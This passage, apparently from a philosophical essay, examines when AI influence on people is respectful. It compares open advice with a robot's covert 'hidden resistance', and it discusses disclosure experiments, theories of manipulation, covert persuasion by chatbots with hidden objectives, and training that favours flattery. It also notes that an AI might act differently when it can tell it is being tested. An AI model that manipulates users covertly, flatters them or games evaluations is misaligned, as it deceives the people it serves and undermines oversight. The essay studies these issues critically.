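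The result also doesn't make covert influence harmless. If the true effect is one percentage point, a chatbot with ten million users could change about 100,000 opinions, and none of these people would know to look for the other side of the argument. Hidden objectives had far larger effects when people were choosing a fitness tracker, perhaps because they cared less about fitness trackers than about economic policy. Even a covert attempt that changes nobody's mind can be disrespectful, much as reading somebody's diary is disrespectful even if you learn nothing from it.

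The success of the open conversation also doesn't show that it was respectful. A chatbot can announce that it will argue for a policy and then, like Anna, leave out whatever might put the listener off. Someone who moves 21 points after hearing only one side was told that the chatbot would try to persuade them, but wasn't told what it left out.

Openness has a real advantage in that people can avoid an influence before it starts, since nobody has to enter an open conversation. A person who doesn't want to discuss economic policy can close the window. To avoid a covert argument, they would have to give up the chatbot they use for recipes and spreadsheets, and they have no reason to do that if they don't know about the argument. The disclosure experiments don't measure this benefit, because participants had to stay for at least a couple of exchanges.

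### Disclosures that add pressure

Disclosing an adviser's interests can make the advice harder to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain put 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh into pairs of one adviser and one chooser. The chooser picked one of two dice to roll for prizes. The prizes for die A were clearly better, and 98% of people in an earlier test had preferred them. In most pairs, however, the adviser got to roll a die only if the chooser picked die B. Some of these advisers had to keep this from the chooser, and others had to disclose it in writing.

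The choosers could see all the prizes, so the adviser had no special knowledge. Of the people advised to pick die B, 53% did so when the adviser hid the incentive and 81% did so when the adviser disclosed it. Those who learned of the incentive trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice, but they also felt more pressure to help the adviser and more uncomfortable about refusing.

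Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, after the pressure people feel when someone on the street asks them for money. The chooser hears the adviser's warning, "be careful, I gain if you choose B", as a request to choose B. In *The paradox of disclosure*, Sah (2023) describes a further pressure, which she calls insinuation anxiety. Once an adviser has admitted to a conflict of interest, turning down the advice can look like accusing the adviser of bias.

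Later experiments found the same effect with strangers on a ferry, who could take $5 for filling in a survey or enter a lottery worth less on average. Only 8% chose the lottery when the man running the survey made no recommendation. Other experiments with the dice tested ways to relieve the pressure.

| Change | Followed the advice before | Followed the advice after |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser discloses the incentive instead of hiding it (dice) | 53% | 81% |
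| The man discloses his bonus instead of hiding it (ferry) | 20% | 42% |
| A third party discloses the incentive instead of the adviser (dice) | 84% | 52% |
| The chooser can revise the decision after the adviser has left (dice) | 88% | 50% |

For some choosers, there was probably nothing wrong with picking a worse prize to help a stranger, since generosity is as much a part of a person's values as wanting a gift card. But many changed their minds once the adviser was out of sight, which suggests that they had wanted to avoid an awkward moment more than they had wanted to help. They had all three grades of openness, because they knew that the adviser was influencing them, how and why, and they still made a choice they didn't stand by.

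An AI may not put people under this kind of pressure, since few users would worry about a chatbot losing a commission. But a company could easily restore the pressure by having the chatbot mention that each sale supports a small family business. And because the effect depends partly on refusing someone face to face, it may be stronger with a robot that is physically present.

Disclosure can also backfire by making an adviser seem more expert. Sah and other colleagues studied recordings of surgeons telling men that they had prostate cancer, in which some surgeons mentioned that surgeons are biased towards surgery. Six months later, 71% of the patients who heard this had chosen surgery, compared with 26% of the others, although the two groups' preferences hadn't differed significantly beforehand. The surgeons weren't randomly assigned to disclose, so other differences between them could explain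 part of that gap. But in a randomised experiment with videos of an actor, the disclosure raised the share choosing surgery from 65% to 74%, and men who heard it trusted the surgeon's expertise more.

This effect doesn't depend on sympathy, so an AI could easily produce it. If an AI medical assistant told patients that a drug's manufacturer had trained it, they might take this as a warning about its motives or as a sign that it knew the drug especially well.

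### Whether respect requires openness

The dice experiments and nagging both show that an influence can be open without being respectful. People also don't strictly need to know about an influence at the time for it to respect them. For example, the lamp at the doorway gives a person a good reason to watch their step even if they never think about the robot.

A stricter requirement would be that the influence must not depend on concealment. That rules out hidden resistance but allows the lamp. There are exceptions, though, because people sometimes ask for concealment. Suppose a nervous chess student tells an AI opponent to lose a few games on purpose and not to say which ones. Announcing each deliberate loss would spoil the plan, so the AI respects the student's wishes better by keeping quiet. Researchers could use the same argument to defend a robot that hides its abilities to improve the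 team's score, but only if its partner had agreed to those terms.

Without such consent, if an influence depends on concealment, that is a strong reason to think it is disrespectful. Like Anna, the influencer is counting on the person not knowing something that would change their response. This can be true even when the influencer means well. If people unfairly distrust AI, a chatbot that poses as a human to correct their mistakes may leave them with more accurate beliefs, but it also prevents them from deciding whom to trust.

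The three grades matter more than openness in general when comparing advice with action. Advisers always reveal that they are trying to influence someone, but in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment people became more critical only when they learned more than that. A silent robot can reveal its method by moving slowly and visibly, but it will usually need words to explain its purpose.

Those words don't have to be advice or come from the robot. In the chatbot experiment, the survey platform showed people the instructions. In the dice experiments, people resisted bad advice better when a third party told them about the adviser's incentive. A notice on the wall explaining what the robot gains from each turn might protect its partner better than the same explanation from the robot.

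## Reasons, refusal and the person's own goals

Openness doesn't always explain whether an influence respects autonomy. Nagging is open but still objectionable, while a lamp over a doorway can help someone who never thinks about who turned it on. Four other features might explain the difference: whether an influence tracks reasons, how easily people can resist it, whether it serves their own goals, and whether it leaves them able to decide well without the AI next time. Both advice and actions can have or lack any of these features.

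### Whether the influence tracks reasons

An influence tracks reasons if the influencer chose it because it shows the person real reasons, and not merely because it works. The philosopher Moti Gorin defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and he thinks someone can be manipulated without having their reasoning bypassed. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) discusses Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks this is the best way to win, and who would presumably use slogans if they worked better.

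In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk gives a two-part definition. A manipulator:

1. aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and
2. disregards whether the method reveals any reasons the person has for doing, thinking or feeling it.

To apply this definition, we can ask whether the influencer would have used the same method even if it revealed no reasons. Klenk discusses the meditation app Headspace, which sends people reminders to be mindful. If its designers would have sent these anyway to keep people using the app, the reminders are manipulative, even if the users have good reasons to meditate. Klenk first called this attitude "carelessness" but later chose "indifference", because many manipulators choose their methods with great care.

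This account explains nagging better than one based on concealment does, because someone who keeps repeating a request isn't trying to reveal a new reason. It also treats words and actions alike, since a robot can show its partner the exit either because the exit matters or only because people who see it tend to comply.

Gorin's politician is a hard case because her voters hear good arguments, understand them and act on them, so it isn't obvious what she has taken from the voters. Perhaps the best answer is that she has made their access to good reasons depend on what wins elections. An AI trained to persuade could be in the same position. In the political experiments described earlier, models were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of facts, but they also became less accurate.

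Klenk's definition is also broad. Parents who distract a toddler instead of explaining something may count as manipulators, and so may many sellers. Klenk accepts this and says that manipulation is often permissible. This is consistent, but it means we need a criterion besides indifference to reasons to tell which influences are wrong.

*The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (Noggle, 2026) discusses a theory that Robert Noggle also defends in a 2025 book. The theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is that manipulation works by inducing a mistake in the person being manipulated. Trickery gives people a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, and pressure gets them to act against their own better judgement. The theory therefore connects two kinds of manipulation that otherwise seem to have little in common.

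People sometimes give in to pressure without making a mistake, which is a difficulty for Noggle's theory. A patient who takes a drug to avoid upsetting the doctor may have correctly judged that a good relationship with the doctor matters more than avoiding the drug. Gorin's politician also seems not to count as manipulative under Noggle's theory, because her voters make no mistake, but she does under Klenk's.

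Massimo Renzo offers a third account, on which a manipulator intentionally interferes with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they do the wrong thing or do the right thing for the wrong reason. The manipulator needs their ability to reason and uses it against them. This fits hidden resistance well, because the robot's plan depends on the person sensibly concluding that an awkward table is easier to turn the other way. The account also answers the objection that victims of manipulation still make their own choices, because on Renzo's view the manipulator uses them through those choices.

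Each of these accounts needs a rule for which reasons count. The robot has a reason to want the door-facing turn, the person has a reason to avoid it, and both have a reason to get the table out. If "real reasons" meant only the ones the robot considered important, one-sided advice would satisfy these accounts.

### When a nudge is evidence

In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), Neil Levy rejects the view, common among both critics and defenders of nudges, that nudges bypass reasoning. He argues that a default often works as an implicit recommendation, as does a doctor's choice to quote survival rates or death rates, and that it is rational to take recommendations into account.

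In one study Levy discusses, 54% of lung specialists said they would order a CT scan for a patient. When other specialists read that someone had already ordered the scan, 71% let it go ahead. The researchers attributed the difference to an irrational bias. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is evidence about whether the patient needs a scan.

Suppose a specialist thinks there is a 50% chance that the scan is justified. They know that their colleague orders 80% of justified scans and 30% of unjustified ones. On learning that the colleague ordered this one, they should update as follows:

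P(justified | ordered) = (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73

But if the hospital's software orders a scan for everyone, the probability stays at 50%. So a default is evidence only if whoever set it was responding to the relevant facts. A company that chooses defaults for profit can exploit customers who mistake them for good-faith recommendations. Levy accepts that people can misuse nudges in this way, and compares bad defaults to lies, which also subvert autonomy by giving people bad reasons.

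Even an honest default has a disadvantage compared with advice, because people aren't told why someone chose it and may not notice that anyone did. Parmer, in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, also worries that being nudged undermines a person's ability to reason well, which is part of guiding oneself. Levy (2017), in *Nudges to reason*, had already answered a related objection from Geoff Keeling, saying that Keeling had shown at most that such nudges *may* threaten autonomy when people use them in certain ways. That seems right, but a designer still has to find out whether a particular nudge threatens autonomy.

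The lamp at the doorway is better than a default because it lets the person see the step for themselves. If the robot lit one side of an unobstructed doorway to suggest which way to go, the person would have to decide whether to trust the suggestion.

### How easily people can refuse

Resistibility is how easily a person can notice, question and decline an influence. Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, uses it to work out when a nudge really leaves people free to choose. He thinks the nudge must leave their options intact and be easy to resist, which requires three things:

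1. The person can become aware of the pressure.
2. They can hold back the inclination that the pressure triggers.
3. Neither the influence nor the situation makes these much harder to do.

Saghai doesn't think the influencer has to announce the pressure. He cites evidence that people unconsciously monitor their behaviour and notice when it conflicts with what they want. A customer who came to a cafeteria for chips might notice they were about to pay for a salad. In a reply to critics, Saghai describes the two abilities as recognising a conflict between goals and resolving it.

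An advantage of this test is that it doesn't require knowing what the influencer was thinking. It also protects people from a well-meaning AI that is wrong, and it explains why a weak push can be hard to resist. In the hidden resistance case, the person at the doorway could easily overpower the robot, but they blame the table, so they don't know there is a push to oppose.

The test doesn't apply when an influence creates a preference where none existed. One of the interventions Saghai lists is an experiment that gave people a false memory of having liked asparagus as children. They then said they liked it more and would pay more for it. If someone had no settled opinion of asparagus, the new preference wouldn't conflict with an existing one. This seriously limits the test's use for judging AI assistants, because people often consult them before making up their minds.

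Kiener (2021), in *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, describes two cases where resistibility seems to give the wrong answer. He adapts one from the case of a real patient, Betty, who has early cervical cancer. She refuses surgery because she feels well and because racial bias keeps her from trusting her Black doctor. In Kiener's version, Betty also thinks that white men from her religious community are almost infallible. The doctor therefore sends a white male nurse from that community to tell her to take the evidence seriously and make her own decision. Betty does so, and consents because of the evidence.

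The doctor's influence was hidden, hard to resist and aimed at a bias, but Kiener thinks Betty's consent was valid. Her consent might not have been valid if she had thought the nurse was telling her to have the surgery and had simply obeyed.

In the other case, a clinical investigator surprises Alan on live television by asking him to join a trial. Alan has publicly claimed that people have a duty to volunteer for research. He sees exactly what the investigator is doing and is experienced enough to dodge the question fairly easily, but he is tired and agrees. Kiener thinks Alan's consent is invalid because the investigator set a trap for him and had a professional duty not to sabotage his decision.

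Kiener concludes that resistibility is an imperfect proxy for the absence of *illegitimate control*, which is pressure that denies someone a fair opportunity to decide freely. Someone who badly needs money will find it very hard to refuse a million pounds for their sofa, but they can still validly agree to sell it. A brave person might find a threat of violence easier to resist than that offer, but giving in to the threat wouldn't be valid consent.

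Good arguments can also be hard to resist, and that is no objection to them. Kiener's verdict on Betty's consent seems right, but the doctor may not have fully respected her reasoning. The doctor got her to look at the evidence by exploiting a prejudice, and she will still have that prejudice when she gets her next diagnosis.

### Whose goals the influence serves

An influence serves a person's own goals if it helps them get what they want by their own standards. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues use the term *exogeneity* for influence that serves outside interests instead, and count it as one of five families of reasons why influence may be wrong. Exogeneity helps explain the difference between Kiener's cases. Betty ended up reasoning about her own health, while the investigator used Alan's reasoning to recruit him for a trial.

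An influence can serve a person's goals without respecting the person. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two reasons. The Kantian reason is that manipulation insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy, even if it benefits them. The welfarist reason, which concerns how well people's lives go, is that people often know better than outsiders what would be good for them. For example, a robot helping someone move a table may assume that the person just wants it out quickly, without knowing about the person's bad knee. Only the welfarist argument gets weaker as an AI learns more about a person.

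Renzo makes a similar point about manipulating someone for their own good. He says the manipulator takes the other person's happiness as a goal but doesn't treat that person as free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

A robot can also respect a person without serving that person's goals. It could say, "This turn is harder for you, but I can't see the door otherwise. Would you mind?" It would be asking a favour for its own benefit, and the person could agree out of generosity.

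People also have conflicting goals. Saghai mentions someone who wants to smoke but would prefer to quit in order to run a marathon. An AI that helps this person quit serves one goal and works against the other. The preference for quitting seems a reasonable guide if the person has said they want help acting on it. Otherwise, the AI would be choosing between their goals for them.

One way to avoid this is to help someone decide well instead of steering them toward a particular choice. *Choosing how to decide* (2026) recommends this for doctors who nudge patients near the end of life. The doctor tells the patient what types of nudges to expect and uses them to help the patient choose a treatment as rationally as possible. The doctor still has to judge what counts as rational, but this approach leaves more for the patient to decide.

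Influencing someone can be justified even if it doesn't respect them. For example, an interrogator is probably justified in manipulating a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, even though this goes against the terrorist's goals. Many philosophers would still say the interrogator should use a non-manipulative method if one would work equally well.

### Deciding without the AI next time

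An influence can help someone choose well once without making them better at choosing. *Aiding Lay Decision Making Using a Cognitive Competencies Approach* describes people's strong tendency to keep a default option. An employee who keeps a good default pension may be saving well for retirement without having learned anything about pensions. If they then move to an employer with a bad default, they will be no better able to recognize that it is bad or choose a better one.

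One reason to consider later judgement is that some damage doesn't show up in a single choice. In the experiment with faces described earlier, the judgements people made before seeing the AI's answer gradually became more biased. If the robot gets the door-facing turn through hidden resistance, its partner learns something false about tables. Reasoned advice teaches the partner how the robot's sensors work, so they may suggest that turn themselves the next time it makes sense.

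But people don't need to learn something from everyone they rely on. An AI that insisted on teaching every user to do their own tax return would ignore what many of them want. It seems enough that people can learn if they want to, and that the AI doesn't make them worse at things they want to do for themselves.

Improving a person's later judgement also doesn't justify every way of doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that opens up new careers and improves her ability to reflect critically. The student may become more autonomous overall, and also better able to see what was wrong with the teacher's manipulation.

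### An AI trained only to get results

Many accounts of manipulation require an intention, such as the intention to lead someone astray. An AI trained only to get results may have no such intention. Suppose a company trains a shopping assistant to sell extended warranties. An honest explanation persuades 40% of customers to buy one, and flattery persuades 45%, so training makes flattery more likely. If the explanation had persuaded 50%, training would have favoured it instead. The assistant would then give good reasons, but only because they sold more warranties, much as Gorin's politician gives good reasons only because they work.

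One could say that manipulation doesn't require intention, or that it does and so this assistant isn't manipulating anyone. Some philosophers say instead that technologies manipulate in a looser sense, or that their influence is "manipulation-like". Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that manipulation is the wrong way to analyse many cases in which algorithms choose what people see online, because we often can't find a manipulative intention or attitude behind those algorithms.

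Klenk answers by looking at a system's *function*. YouTube's "watch next" algorithm has the function of keeping people watching, whether or not anyone intended a particular recommendation. On his view, its influence is manipulative because its choice of video isn't explained by any aim of showing the viewer a reason to watch. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, also define manipulation without requiring the AI to intend it. They ask whether its output is likely to change people's beliefs or behaviour by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making.

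How we judge people offers some precedent for this. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. It seems plausible that Joan is manipulating them into feeling guilty, even though she doesn't consciously intend to. Marcia Baron thinks that aiming to get someone to do what one wants, while being reckless about the means, can be enough for manipulation. The company that trains the assistant meets that description if it rewards sales and doesn't check how the assistant makes them.

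Klenk's approach seems the most useful for an AI, but it could count nearly every trained system as manipulative, a risk he acknowledges. In 2021, he also suggested that most machines couldn't aim to reveal reasons because they couldn't even understand cause and effect. That objection looks dated now that language models can explain and criticise reasons at length, but this ability matters only if it affects how they influence people.

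Rewarding the assistant only when a customer buys something suitable would help customers but wouldn't fully solve the problem, because flattery might still be the quickest way to get people to the right product.

Engineers can test whether an AI tracks reasons, and they can do so more directly than with a person. They could make the robot's sensors work equally well in both directions and see whether it still recommends the door-facing turn. If it does, and still gives its sensors as the reason, it isn't tracking that reason. Passing the test would be weaker evidence than failing it, since an AI might behave differently if it could tell it was being tested.

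### The four cases compared

The four ways of moving the table differ in most of these features, as well as in openness and completeness.

| | Open about the aim | Complete | Tracks reasons | Easy to resist | Serves the person's goals | Helps later judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned advice | Yes | Yes | Yes, if chosen to inform | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| One-sided advice | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
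| Visible demonstration | Mostly | Mostly | Yes, if chosen to inform | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Hidden resistance | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |

Each method gets the table through the door and makes the person use the turn they like less, so the methods serve the person's goals equally well and don't differ in that column. One-sided advice is only partly resistible because the person can refuse it but doesn't know about the weight, which might be their best reason to refuse.

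Visible demonstration uses no words, but it does nearly as well as reasoned advice and better than one-sided advice. The four cases differ in several ways at once, so we can't tell from them which features matter. The next table starts with the two best methods and changes one feature at a time.

| What changes | Reasoned advice | Visible demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| It no longer tracks reasons | The robot gives the same true reasons, but would have said anything that worked | The robot shows the same picture, but would have shown anything that worked |
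| It is harder to resist | The robot repeats its advice until the person gives in | The robot doesn't stop and wait, but keeps turning |
| It serves the person less well | The robot recommends a turn that only saves its own battery | The robot demonstrates a turn that only saves its own battery |
| It no longer helps later judgement | The robot says "turn this way" and tells the person to ask again next time | The robot shows an arrow instead of what its camera sees |

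Each column keeps the channel fixed. In both, the influence is clearly less respectful when the person can't resist it. It is also less respectful when it stops tracking reasons, although the person may not be able to tell that it has. The battery case is less clear, because a robot can respectfully ask for help with its own goals if it says that they are its own. The arrow is fine for someone who only wants directions, but it is a loss for someone who wants to understand the robot.

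Going across a row changes the channel but keeps the features roughly the same, and this seems to make much less difference. A robot that keeps repeating itself and one that keeps turning both wear the person down, though the turning robot also makes it physically harder to refuse. Similarly, a robot could light up the step by the door or say "There's a step on your left". Both tell the person the same useful fact and leave them free to decide what to do about it.

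A robot can't explain or argue without words, so switching from speech to another channel can also change other features of the influence. Speaking is better if the person needs an explanation, but a warning light may be better when there isn't time to talk.

### Preferring advice as a rule

A defender of advice could accept all this and still argue that robots should give advice rather than steer silently. Advice probably has the right features more often, and it is easier to check because the person at least knows there is something to question. On this view, whether a robot speaks or acts is an imperfect proxy, like resistibility in Kiener's account, and it is useful because the thing it stands for is hard to observe.

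Suppose that speaking would be the more respectful choice in 80 out of 100 situations and acting in the other 20. A robot that always spoke would choose correctly 80 times, while one that judged each situation with 70% accuracy would choose correctly only 70 times. Judging each situation would be better than always speaking only if the robot were right more than 80% of the time. An AI trained to get results might also be biased towards thinking that its own steering was harmless.

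I think this is a good reason to make advice the default. The reason is weaker when someone profits from the rule, because they can follow it and still mislead people, as the bookselling chatbot did. A better rule would require the AI to give its reasons, mention the main drawback and accept a refusal. Engineers can also check some silent actions quite easily. They could detect hidden resistance from a record of the forces on the table, but a transcript of one-sided advice wouldn't necessarily show them what the robot had left out.

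People don't always feel more respected when someone tries to persuade them directly, so the rule can't be justified on that basis either. In a study reported in *And How Would That Make You Feel?*, people thought a nudge based on what others do threatened their autonomy less than a direct persuasion message did. This doesn't settle which was more respectful, but it suggests that open persuasion can seem intrusive.

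### What current rules cover

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that the ban applies only when a technique causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. It covers techniques whose objective or effect is to distort behaviour. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and helps people make informed choices.

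Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude permits influence through evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, tells them not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, including through selective emphasis or omission. These rules mainly concern features that both words and actions can have, and neither company treats influence as acceptable just because it is verbal.

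Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind define manipulation as influence that bypasses or degrades a person's ability to reason. They count an attempt to manipulate someone as a harm even if it fails, and measure it separately from harmful outcomes. In their experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, models that used manipulative tactics more often weren't consistently more successful at influencing people. A regulator that looked only for harmful outcomes could therefore miss a model that often tried to manipulate people and failed.
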